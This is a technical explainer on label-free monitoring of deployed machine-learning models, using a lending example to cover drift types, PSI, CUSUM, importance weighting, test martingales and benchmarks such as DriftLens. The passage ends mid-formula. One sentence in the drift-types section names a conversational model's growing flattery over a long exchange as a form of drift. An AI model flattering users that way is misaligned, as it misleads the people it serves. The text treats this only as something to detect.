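# Detecting drift and switching strategies at runtime without ground-truth labels

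## Drift, missing labels and runtime switching

A machine-learning model learns from past cases and is then deployed to judge new ones. Over time, the new cases may start to differ from the old ones, or their right answers may change. Such a change is called *drift*, and it can make the model less accurate without making it slower or less confident. An operator can find harmful drift by counting mistakes if the right answers arrive quickly. When they arrive late or never, the operator needs a *label-free monitor*, a check that uses only the running model's inputs, outputs and internal activity. A *switching rule* determines how the system responds to the monitor's signal, usually by handing the work to a *fallback*, which can be another model, a more cautious policy or a person.

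A lender might use a model to decide on two-year personal loans. The model estimates the chance that an applicant will default from the income, debts, employment and credit history on the application. The correct answer for each case, called its *ground-truth label*, is whether the borrower defaulted, which nobody knows on the day of the decision. If the model's estimates become inaccurate in January and the first of the resulting bad loans doesn't default until October, the lender could make nine months of badly chosen loans before it sees a loss.

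### Types of drift

Let x be an application and y its label. P(x) is the distribution of incoming applications, P(y) gives the shares of borrowers who default and who repay, and P(y|x) is the probability of each outcome given an application's contents. Researchers classify drift by which of these changes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) also classifies the types by whether they can be detected without labels, and the last column below follows that classification.

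| Type | What changes | Loan example | Visible without labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate drift | P(x) changes, P(y\|x) stays the same | An advertising campaign brings in many young applicants with short credit histories | Yes |
| Label drift | P(y) changes, P(x\|y) stays the same | A downturn doubles the share of defaulters, who look the same on paper as defaulters did before | Partly |
| Concept drift | P(y\|x) changes | Living costs rise, and an income that used to cover the repayments no longer does | No, if P(x) stays the same |

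Terms for drift vary between authors. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, uses "label drift" for a shift in the model's own predictions, the closest substitute for P(y) that an operator can monitor without labels.

Label drift also changes P(y|x), even though the model still ranks applicants in the right order. Suppose 5% of borrowers default, and one applicant's profile is twice as common among defaulters as among those who repay. By Bayes' rule, that applicant's chance of default is about 9.5%. If the overall default rate rises to 10%, the same profile carries a chance of about 18%. The usual performance figures also change. A model that flags 60% of future defaulters and wrongly flags 10% of good payers is right 88.5% of the time when 5% default and 87% when 10% do, while the share of its flags that are correct rises from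 24% to 40%. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, warn that detectors built on the overall error rate can raise false alarms in this situation, and they track the two per-class rates (here 60% and 90%) instead. For credit models, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, argue that no single metric separates a changed default rate from a changed relation between application and outcome.

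Real changes usually involve more than one row of the table. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give the example of medical diagnosis, where an epidemic raises the share of patients with a disease while mutations and vaccines alter its symptoms. A downturn affects the lender in a similar way, changing both who applies and who can repay. For a conversational model, "drift" also covers changes in the model's own behaviour, such as growing flattery over a long exchange.

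### Harmful and benign drift

The lender can live with drift that leaves the error rate alone. Podkopaev and Ramdas make the distinction exact with a tolerance that the operator picks in advance. Let R_S be the model's average loss on data like those it learned from, and R_T its average loss on live data. Drift is harmful when

R_T > R_S + ε,

and benign otherwise. If the loan model made 12% errors at launch and the lender sets ε at five percentage points, harmful drift begins once the error rate passes 17%. The campaign that attracts young applicants could fall on either side of that line, depending on how well the model reads a short credit history.

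The apparent size of a change is a poor guide to how much it harms a model. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones. Shifting the digit's position, arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye, did the most damage, while some other distortions did no significant harm. Their test needs at least some labels to estimate R_T. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the labels with a second model that estimates the first one's errors. Any such replacement relies on assumptions, because unlabelled data alone cannot determine a model's accuracy.

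### Why labels come late or never

In credit, labels arrive late partly because of how default is defined. British bank-capital law (*Capital Requirements*) counts a borrower as in default when a material payment is more than 90 days overdue, or sooner if the bank considers full repayment unlikely. A payment missed in month six may therefore not produce a default label until month nine. Full repayment can't be confirmed until the loan ends. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the label delay in consumer credit at 12 to 36 months.

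Some labels never come. The lender cannot learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Prati and de Faria write the two problems into one expression: the label of case k is available at time t only if

1[k + Δ_k ≤ t] · A_k = 1,

where Δ_k is the delay and A_k is 1 if anyone ever supplies the label and 0 if not. For a rejected applicant A_k is 0. An error rate computed from approved loans alone is biased, since the model itself chose the sample. The lender can repair this by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and watching what they do, which costs money. Without such an audit, as Prati and de Faria point out, nobody can validate an estimate for the rejected group.

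Fraud labels arrive when a cardholder complains or an investigation closes. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay at the payments company Ant International. Of the fraud labels for April and May 2026 transactions that had arrived by late October, about 66% came within 30 days, 94% within 90 and 99% within 135. The true delays are probably a little longer, because the count leaves out labels that had yet to arrive. A fraud total for transactions a month old therefore misses about a third of the cases that will surface, and a chart that doesn't correct for the delay makes fraud seem to fall towards the present.

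In medicine, outcome labels can take anywhere from hours to months to arrive, and the model can alter them, according to *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI after deployment. If a warning score prompts early treatment and the patient recovers, the record may look like a false alarm. Automation can also remove the people who used to supply the labels. When software reports normal chest X-rays by itself, hospitals lose the audits that compare one radiologist's reading with another's. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays.

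*A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) calls label delay "infinite" when the labels never reach the learner. This is often the case in open-ended conversation, because for much of what people ask a chat model, no later event shows whether the reply was right. A request for advice on a quarrel, for example, has many acceptable answers and no set time when they can be checked. Users can rate a reply, but a rating records whether they liked it. Paid reviewers can grade a sample of replies, but only after the fact.

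### The runtime loop

Suppose the lender runs its monitor once a week. The monitor collects a *window* of recent cases, say the last 400 applications with the model's scores, and computes a signal from them. A common choice in banking is the Population Stability Index (PSI), which sorts cases into bands and compares the share a_i now in each band with the share r_i in the reference data:

PSI = Σ (a_i − r_i) · ln(a_i / r_i).

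If 25% of the reference scores were in the low band, 50% in the middle and 25% in the high band, and this week's shares are 45%, 42% and 13%, the PSI is 0.21.

Solozobov describes 0.2 as the usual industry threshold, so this week's reading raises an alarm. How reliable an alarm is depends on the number of records in the window. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, drew daily batches for 30 days from an unchanging data set and applied PSI with ten bands and the 0.2 threshold. Sampling noise alone set off the alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150, on fewer than two with 200, and on none with 400.

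The switching rule then determines the response to an alarm. The lender might wait for a second alarm the following week before switching. Solozobov proposes a graded response in which, depending on severity, the operator sends more cases to manual review, adopts a more conservative policy, calls in a model committee or rolls the model back entirely. In the loan example, the fallback could be an older, simpler scorecard, with human underwriters for large sums. The lender has to check the fallback too, since a downturn that makes the model less accurate may also affect the scorecard.

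Finally, the rule needs a condition for returning to the model. If the lender returned whenever PSI fell below 0.2, the system would switch back and forth from week to week when PSI hovered near that value. A lower threshold for returning, such as four weeks under 0.1, prevents most of this. If the young applicants are there to stay, however, PSI will remain high as long as the lender compares them with the old reference data. The lender must then wait for a retrained model, or for evidence that the drift is benign, before switching back. Meanwhile, the lender can run the old model in *shadow mode*, scoring every application without using the scores to make decisions.

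### False alarms against delay

The *false-alarm rate* is how often a monitor fires when nothing harmful has happened. The *detection delay* is the time, or the number of cases, between the start of harmful drift and the alarm. A single threshold controls both. In this example, the lender's weekly signal is scaled so that it follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 while the model is sound, and harmful drift raises the average to 1.

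| Alarm threshold | False alarms | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | One in 20 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 2.33 | One in 100 weeks | About 11 weeks |

At 400 applications a week, the higher threshold avoids four false alarms per hundred weeks but exposes about 2,800 more applications to a damaged model. Which threshold is better depends on how much a needless switch and a bad loan each cost. At the lower threshold, each weekly check has a one in 20 chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one over a year is 93%. Podkopaev and Ramdas found the same effect in simulation, where a statistical bound with a 10% error rate for a single check soon exceeded that rate when they recomputed it as data came in.

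A monitor can improve on these numbers by using earlier readings as well as the latest one. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the Shewhart chart, which uses only the latest observation, with the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which adds up evidence over time and never lets the total fall below zero. For the lender's signal, CUSUM adds each week's reading minus 0.5 to the total. Readings of 0.9, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.4 would all stay below a threshold of 1.64, but the running total would be 0.4, 1.1, 1.4 and then 2.3, which crosses a CUSUM threshold of 2 in the fourth week.

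Memory reduces the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms but doesn't remove it. In a simulated series by Xie and colleagues, the average moves by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. A CUSUM threshold of 2 catches the change 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would be quicker but sets off a false alarm at observation 112. Xie and colleagues also show that when false alarms are rare, no method can bring the average delay much below |ln α| / D, where α is the false-alarm rate and D measures how far apart the distributions before and after the change are. For the lender's shift of one standard deviation, each tenfold cut in false alarms adds at least about 4.6 readings to the delay. For a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, it adds about 460.

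Under this theory, any change in distribution is worth detecting. The lender has no need to detect benign drift, so alarms over it add to the false alarms that occur by chance.

### Filters, monitors and fixes in training

The monitors described so far track changes over time, whereas a *filter* checks each request separately. The lender might send an application to an underwriter whenever the stated income lies outside the range in the training data, or whenever the model's estimate falls close to the cut-off. The filter diverts only that application, while a monitor can divert the whole stream. A filter can miss a drop of a few per cent in typical incomes because every application may still pass, and a monitor can miss a single forged application because it hardly changes a weekly average. The two are easy to combine by monitoring the share of applications that the filter diverts. A rise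 from 3% to 9% in a month would be worth investigating. Some chat services use filters to send individual messages to a different model.

Filters, monitors, output corrections and switching rules are all *runtime safeguards*. They act while the model runs and leave its weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged. A *training-time fix* changes the weights to remove a fault before deployment. If the lender had known before launch that its model made errors on applicants with short credit histories, it could have added labelled examples and retrained the model. The improvement would have applied to every later applicant without a monitor having to raise an alarm. After concept drift, the lender has no labelled examples of the new pattern until new loans mature. It can bring in a fallback the same week, but the fault stays in the model and the fallback helps only if the monitor raises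 an alarm.

Banks already use both remedies. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US regulators, says that a model that no longer performs as expected may need an overlay (a correction applied to its output), an adjustment or redevelopment. The guidance calls for banks to compare outputs with real outcomes, and it does not cover generative or agentic AI.

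## What unlabelled data can prove about a model's errors

Given enough applications, the lender can measure a change in P(x) as precisely as it likes. The model's accuracy is harder to measure because it also depends on outcomes that nobody has seen yet. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can reliably estimate accuracy on new unlabelled cases unless it assumes something about how the data have changed. Assuming that only the inputs changed, for example, can make an exact answer possible, but the lender needs labels to check that assumption.

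### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose the loan model judges 1,000 new applications and predicts 800 repayments and 200 defaults. The loans could turn out in either of these ways:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to repay, and repaid | 740 | 500 |
| Predicted to repay, but defaulted | 60 | 300 |
| Predicted to default, and defaulted | 160 | 100 |
| Predicted to default, but repaid | 40 | 100 |
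| Accuracy | 90% | 60% |

The applications, the model's predictions, its confidence and its internal activity are identical in the two worlds. A label-free monitor can use only this information, so it gives the same reading in both. A reading of 90% would be 30 points too high in world B. A reading of 75% would be wrong by 15 points in either world, which is the smallest possible worst-case error.

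Alarms have the same problem. A monitor that fires 5% of the time in world A also fires 5% of the time in world B, so its chance of detecting the drift is no better than its false-alarm rate. More unlabelled data doesn't help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this point about prediction sets, which are lists of possible labels meant to include the right one: extra unlabelled cases describe the inputs more precisely but don't narrow down which labels go with them. Solozobov tested pure concept drift and measured exactly zero change in every label-free metric.

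Garg and colleagues also give the exact condition under which accuracy on new data can be determined without labels. Suppose the operator knows the full distribution of the old inputs and labels, and the full distribution of the new inputs. The operator can then determine the accuracy of any given classifier if and only if this knowledge, together with the assumptions, leaves just one possible P(y|x) for the new data. If two remain possible, some classifier is more accurate under one than under the other. An operator who could determine the accuracy of every classifier could also pick out the best one, so in general estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible model for the new data.

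The theorem doesn't rule out estimates that work on many real changes. One such estimate, average thresholded confidence, was proposed by Garg and colleagues. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases below it equals the model's known error rate, then uses the share of new cases below that threshold to estimate the new error rate. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, the estimate was off by an average of 0.8 percentage points when the new photographs came from a different collection process. It was off by 18.3 points in one test where the new images showed subtypes of objects that were missing from the training data. The method depends on the old threshold still separating the right number of errors, and an operator without labels wouldn't know that the second estimate was so much worse.

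### Covariate drift: reweighting old cases

If P(y|x) has stayed the same, the lender can estimate the new error rate from old labelled cases. *Importance weighting* counts each old case more or less heavily according to how common its type has become:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x).

The estimated error rate is the average of the old errors, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose the advertising campaign raises the share of applicants with short credit histories from 20% to 50%.

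| Credit history | Share of old cases | Error rate | Share now | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 80% | 10% | 50% | 0.625 |
| Short | 20% | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |

The old error rate was 12%. The weighted error rate is 0.8 × 0.625 × 10% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 20% = 15%. That is below the lender's limit of 17%, so this drift is benign. It would become harmful if short histories made up more than 70% of applications.

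The old data must contain every type of case that now arrives. If the campaign brings in people with no credit history and the lender has never lent to such people, it has no old loans to reweight for them. Rare types cause a milder problem. If only ten of 1,000 old loans had gone to people with short histories, those ten would supply half of the estimate.

The estimate is also wrong if P(y|x) has changed. Applicants who respond to an advertisement may default more often than earlier applicants with the same file, and the weights can't reflect that. Faulty data can also make the estimate wrong. If a software update starts recording monthly income in the annual income field, weighting treats the low figures as a sign of a poorer population. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) addresses settings where population changes and data faults occur together, and notes that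 most earlier work makes strong assumptions about where a change comes from.

### Label drift: correcting the share of flagged cases

Label drift leaves the model's two per-class rates unchanged, so the lender can work backwards from the share of applications that the model flags to the share of defaulters. Let π be the share of defaulters, TPR the share of defaulters that the model flags, and FPR the share of good payers that it wrongly flags. Then

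flagged share = TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π),

which gives

π = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

A lender to high-risk borrowers has a model with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2. This month the model flags 41% of applications, so the share of defaulters is (0.41 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 30%. The model correctly classifies 90% of defaulters and 80% of non-defaulters, so its accuracy is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 83%.

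If 10% of borrowers defaulted at launch, accuracy was 81% then and has since risen slightly, while the default rate has tripled. The lender is still worse off, because missed defaulters have risen from 1% of all applicants to 3%. A monitor that tracks only accuracy would not detect that increase.

Dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies sampling noise. With 400 applications, the estimate of 30% has a margin of about seven points either way, even if the lender knows both rates exactly. For a model with a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.4, the margin would be nearly 50 points, too wide to be useful.

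The error is larger if the drift isn't label drift. Suppose the default rate is still 10%, but rising household debt makes many good payers look like defaulters. The model again flags 41% of applicants, made up of 9% who are defaulters and 32% who are good payers. It misses the other defaulters, 1% of applicants, so its accuracy is 67%. The lender, seeing the same 41% flagged, would calculate 83%.

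Garg and colleagues show that this ambiguity can remain even when the operator knows that the change is either covariate drift or label drift. In their example, the inputs come from two overlapping bell curves, one for each class, and the share of inputs from each curve changes. Either kind of drift could produce the new inputs, but the two imply different error rates for every classifier.

In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) measured how much an estimate of accuracy change can depend on the type of drift assumed. They used records of COVID-19 tests in which 40% of both younger and older people were positive, then raised the rates to 50% for younger people and 80% for older people. The true accuracy gap between the old and new data was 15.5 percentage points. A method that assumes label drift estimated 26.3 points,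 and one that assumes covariate drift estimated 1.6.

Their own method allows the labels and a few inputs to change together, and assumes that the other inputs keep the same distribution for any given values of the labels and those few inputs. It estimated 16.7 points. On real differences between places and years in three data sets, the continuous version of the method had a typical error of 1.7 to 2.9 points, compared with 2.1 to 5.2 for the two older methods. But if too many inputs change at once, several answers again fit the same unlabelled data.

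### Monitoring that stays valid however often one looks

These methods estimate accuracy for one batch, but a monitor repeats its check for as long as the model runs. Repeating an ordinary test this way eventually produces a false alarm, as Farran notes in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026).

A *test martingale* avoids this by treating monitoring as a series of bets. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets on each new reading at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. Its wealth stays at 1 on average while nothing changes, and grows if the data change in the direction of the bets. An *e-process* is more general. While nothing changes, its average wealth may fall below 1 but can't exceed it, whenever the operator chooses to stop.

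By *Ville's inequality* (1939), a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1/c chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by c. An alarm set at 100 times the stake therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, whether the lender checks once a month or after every application. If the chance were 2%, a gambler who staked 1 and always stopped on reaching 100 would leave with at least 2 on average, which is impossible in a fair game.

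*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses bets of this kind. Its monitor scores how strange each case is and computes a p-value, which is roughly the share of cases at least as strange as the new one. If nothing has changed, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. A bet on low values multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p, which then averages 1. P-values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.3 would take the wealth from 1 to 1.4, 1.82, 2.64 and 3.17. If every p-value were 0.1, the wealth would pass 100 at the fourteenth case.

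Ville's inequality limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee detection. If the strangeness score depends only on the inputs, pure concept drift leaves the bets fair, so the wealth doesn't tend to grow even as the error rate rises. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) applies martingales to a model's risk, and notes that stronger guarantees about the future would require limits on where a shift begins, how strong it is or how fast it grows.

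The bets are also fair only if the order of the cases carries no information while the model is sound, a property called *exchangeability*. Loan applications may not be exchangeable. If more students apply every September, the alarm could go off in the autumn even though nothing is wrong.

### Estimated errors in place of true ones

The monitor in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* uses a second model to estimate the deployed model's errors, and looks for harm in those estimates. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues argue that errors can be easier to predict than labels, since the second model only has to recognise the groups on which the deployed model does badly. In their experiments on tabular data, however, the estimates explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the true errors.

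Amoukou and colleagues therefore use the second model only to separate large errors from small ones. On labelled old data, they choose the threshold on estimated error that catches as many large errors as possible while keeping false flags to at most 20% of the cases above it. After deployment, the monitor tracks the share of cases above this threshold.

In the loan example, the model makes errors on 12% of old cases. Suppose the second model flags 10% of old cases, of which 8 points are real errors and 2 are false flags. It now flags 25% of live cases. If false flags still make up no more than 2 points, at least 23% of live cases are errors, which is well above the limit of 17%. In general,

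live error rate ≥ live flagged share − old false-flag share.

The monitor also subtracts a margin for sampling error. As Podkopaev and Ramdas did with labelled data, it takes this margin from a *confidence sequence*, a set of bounds that hold simultaneously at all times. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a level the operator sets in advance.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on 7,273 artificial drifts in data on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health. They held back part of the training data, such as most cases with a high value of one input, and gradually brought it back after deployment. They also trained models on 2014 census data from individual US states to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and ran them on data from other states and later years. They compared the method with a simpler monitor that averages the estimated errors.

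| Data | Monitor | Harmful drifts detected | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial drifts | Threshold | 83% | 11% |
| Artificial drifts | Average | 67% | 41% |
| Census | Threshold | 48% | 1.9% |
| Census | Average | 1% | 19% |

In the census test, the change began at case 3,300 and the threshold monitor raised its alarm at case 3,727 on average, a delay of about 430 cases. It missed just over half of the harmful drifts. Some of these were probably small, because any rise in the error rate counted as harmful.

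The results on artificial drifts are harder to compare because the two percentages describe different sets of events. Amoukou and colleagues counted a drift as harmful if the same monitor would have raised an alarm with access to the true errors, which gave 2,971 harmful drifts for the threshold monitor and 1,218 for the averaging one. The table also shows a more sensitive version of the threshold test, which compares live cases with the 8% of errors that the second model caught on old data instead of the full 12%. The version that uses 12% raised fewer false alarms but detected far fewer drifts, and none in the house-price data.

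The proof assumes that false flags don't become more common after deployment. If they rose from 2% to 12% of cases in the loan example, the true error rate could be as low as 13%, which would make the alarm false. Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption held in only about half of their tests. Where it failed, the increase was often less than one percentage point, which would rarely matter in practice. They show that subtracting the increase from the bound would restore the guarantee, but an operator can't measure the increase without labels.

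Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, found a clearer failure when they gradually added noise to ImageNet photographs. For ordinary classification errors, the assumption failed and the bound became invalid later in the stream. They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, under which errors that the monitor misses can offset extra false flags, and used the model's own uncertainty instead of a second model.

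Schirmer and colleagues designed their monitor for models that keep adjusting themselves to unlabelled inputs after deployment. It raised an alarm within 25 steps under the strongest noise and raised none on unchanged images. With a model that did not adjust itself, even the weaker assumption failed throughout the test with the strongest noise. They note that checking this assumption requires labelled data from the live stream.

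Neither monitor reacts to pure concept drift, because it leaves the estimated errors unchanged. Detectors that measure disagreement between models also depend on assumptions, as *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) states for its own guarantee. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) avoids such assumptions by adding a small number of true labels.

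### Weighted martingales and the cause of an alarm

An ordinary test martingale can raise an alarm over benign covariate drift. Prinster and colleagues reduce these alarms by adding importance weighting. When short credit histories become more common, their monitor gives more weight to old cases with short histories before computing a p-value. If P(y|x) is unchanged and the weights are right, the p-values are again evenly spread and the martingale's bets stay fair.

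This main martingale is not label-free. Its strangeness score is typically the gap between the model's prediction and the true outcome, so the lender could not update it until outcomes arrived. A companion martingale uses only the inputs. It tells the main one when to start reweighting, and the two together suggest a cause:

| Inputs-only martingale | Weighted martingale | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
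| Detects a change | No alarm | Benign covariate drift |
| Detects a change | Alarm | Covariate drift too severe for reweighting |
| No change detected | Alarm | Concept drift |

Prinster and colleagues tested this on US medical-expenditure data with a benign change in the inputs after 500 cases. The model's prediction intervals still contained the right answer at least 90% of the time, as intended. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not. On artificially brightened images, the weighted martingale stayed below its alarm threshold at mild and medium levels of brightening and crossed it at the most severe.

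They also introduced concept drift into three data sets and compared the detection delay with that of the labelled method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which tracks the loss directly. Both methods had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

| Data | Weighted martingale | Tracking the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 cases | 537 cases |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 cases | 603 cases |
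| Superconductors | 173 cases | 803 cases |

This advantage may arise partly because the weighted martingale responds to any change in P(y|x), whereas loss tracking has to establish that the loss has risen. The gap narrowed when Prinster and colleagues relaxed the guarantee to an average of at least 20,000 cases between false alarms. The delays for bicycle rentals were then almost equal, at 156 cases for the martingale and 154 for the fastest version of loss tracking.

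The false-alarm guarantee holds only if the estimated weights are correct. If they are wrong, the weighted martingale can raise an alarm even though P(y|x) hasn't changed, and the lender may retrain a sound model. The diagnosis can also be wrong if the inputs-only martingale fails to detect a change in the inputs, because covariate drift would then look like concept drift.

The general theorem also requires that the next case not depend on the order of earlier cases, though it may depend on which cases they were. Prinster and colleagues omitted this condition from the first four versions of the paper and added it after a review with the AI model Claude Opus 5 revealed the omission. They give a counterexample with three observations in which the p-values are not independent without the condition. Their covariate-drift monitor satisfies the condition under its own assumptions, so the experiments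 remain valid. The guarantee may not cover a system whose inputs depend on the order of earlier cases, for example because each decision affects who applies next.

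## Benchmark tests of label-free drift detectors

Benchmarks test label-free detectors without the assumptions that the proofs need. Researchers take data with known labels, hide the labels from a detector, and count how often it raises an alarm when the data have changed. The counts apply only to the kinds of drift in the test, so a good result on covariate drift doesn't show that the detector can catch pure concept drift.

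Like PSI, most detectors compare a recent window of cases with a reference window. Some compare the inputs, some the model's confidence, and some the answers of several models.

### Input distributions

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one feature at a time. For income, the KS statistic is the largest difference between the two windows in the share of applicants earning less than any given amount. If 30% of old applicants and 45% of new ones earn under 25,000 a year, and no other amount gives a larger difference, the statistic is 0.15. A lender with 100 features needs 100 tests, so each test needs a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, so 5% overall becomes 0.05% per feature.

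*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole applications. It uses a kernel, which scores the similarity of two cases x and y:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²).

The score is 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a speed set by σ. MMD then compares similarity within the windows with similarity between them:

MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 · average k(old, new).

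If pairs of old applications have an average similarity of 0.6, pairs of new ones also average 0.6, and pairs of one old and one new application average 0.5, then MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. A *permutation test* checks whether chance could explain this value. It pools all the applications, splits them at random into two groups and recomputes MMD², perhaps 100 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits reach 0.2, the detector raises an alarm.

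A *classifier two-sample test* trains a second classifier to tell old applications from new ones. It needs no outcomes, since the lender knows the date of every application. If the two windows have the same distribution, the classifier does no better than random guessing on average. Suppose it is right on 62 of 100 held-out applications, half of them old and half new. Random guessing would get at least 62 right only about 1% of the time, so the lender can conclude that the inputs have changed.

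A permutation test on MMD is slow because it compares every pair of cases and repeats this for each random split. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express divide the data into small batches instead. They measure the distance from each batch of training data to a batch of reference data and to a batch of new data, then use a t-test to check whether the two distances differ on average. With a limit of about 100 million computing steps, the permutation test could use only 100 new cases, while the batched version could use 10,000.

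Tan and colleagues simulated small changes in data with 100 features and ran each condition 100 times. They compared batches using MMD, the earth mover's distance and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The earth mover's distance is the least movement of data points needed to turn one batch into the other, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two densities. All the tests had false-alarm rates of 3% to 6%. The table gives the share of drifts that each test missed.

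| Test | Every average rises by 0.04 standard deviations | Every variance rises by 1% | Every pair of features gains a correlation of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS, feature by feature | 0% | 95% | 99% |
| MMD | 1% | 96% | 3% |
| Earth mover's distance | 89% | 16% | 91% |
| KL divergence | 91% | 16% | 0% |

No test did well on all three changes. The KS test missed nearly every change in correlation because each feature, taken alone, kept its old distribution. In lending, for example, large debts might shift from applicants with high incomes to applicants with low ones. The distributions of debt and income could each stay the same while many applicants became riskier.

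Tan and colleagues also trained a small neural network to combine the four results, using past drifts with known answers. The network was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the best single test. These percentages are a poor measure of a detector because 12 of the 13 test conditions contained drift, so a detector that always fired would have been right 92% of the time.

The ranking of detectors can change completely with the type of drift. Singh used real census records and gradually raised people's ages by 5 to 20 years, leaving the other 13 features unchanged. The KS test detected the larger changes on up to 90% of days. A classifier trained to separate old records from new ones detected drift on at most 46%, and MMD with its default kernel detected almost nothing. A separate test for each feature can easily find a change in one of them, but that change may hardly affect how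 similar whole records are.

### Embeddings and DriftLens

For images and text, detectors often compare *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a neural network computes to represent its inputs. Comparing raw inputs is often less useful because, for example, two photographs of the same street can differ in every pixel.

DriftLens, from Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time*, summarises the embeddings in each window by their averages μ and their covariances Σ, which describe how the numbers vary together. It first compresses the embeddings, in most tests to 150 numbers. It then calculates the Fréchet distance between the baseline b and the new window w:

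‖μ_b − μ_w‖² + Tr(Σ_b + Σ_w − 2√(Σ_b Σ_w)),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For a single number, this is the squared change in the average plus the squared change in the standard deviation. If the average moves from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, the distance is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

To set the alarm threshold, DriftLens draws 10,000 random windows from data without drift, calculates their distances, discards the largest 1% and uses the largest remaining distance as the threshold. It repeats this procedure for each predicted class, which can help an operator find the source of an alarm. When Greco and colleagues gave photographs of the sea to a classifier that had not been trained on that category, the distance rose most for the classes "glacier" and "mountain", so an operator could start by checking recent images in those two classes.

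Greco and colleagues tested DriftLens on 17 combinations of data and classifier, covering text, images and speech. In many of them, the drift came from a class left out of training, such as science articles given to a classifier trained only on world news, business and sport. In another test, they trained a classifier on biographies in which every nurse was a woman and everyone else was a man, then reversed the pattern. Between 5% and 20% of the cases in a drifted window came from the new source.

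The score is the harmonic mean of the share of clean windows that trigger no alarm and the share of drifted windows that trigger one. A detector that raises no alarm on 99% of clean windows and catches 70% of drifted ones scores 0.82, while a detector that raises an alarm on every window scores 0.

| Data | DriftLens | Best of four rivals, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Eight larger cases | 0.82 | 0.57 |
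| Nine smaller cases | 0.92 | 0.69 |

DriftLens was also at least five times faster than the other detectors, taking at most 0.2 seconds per window on a laptop. Its lead in accuracy may be partly due to the settings. The other detectors, which included MMD and the KS test, ran at their default 5% significance level, while DriftLens used a threshold that about 1% of clean windows should exceed. For two of the other detectors, Greco and colleagues also limited the amount of reference data to keep the running time below 30 seconds.

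The benchmark counts any window with drifted cases as drift, whether or not the model makes more errors. A class missing from training certainly causes errors, because the classifier cannot output the correct label, but the blurred images that Greco and colleagues also used may not. The test windows also contained nearly equal numbers of each class, whereas in live data the mix of classes changes, and that alone can move the average embedding and trigger an alarm.

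### Model confidence

Confidence-based detectors use the probabilities that a model assigns to its answers. Average thresholded confidence estimates accuracy from these probabilities, while a drift detector only has to check whether their distribution has changed.

One common method is a *deep ensemble*, a set of neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The detector calculates the entropy of the prediction for each case,

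H = −Σ p_i ln p_i,

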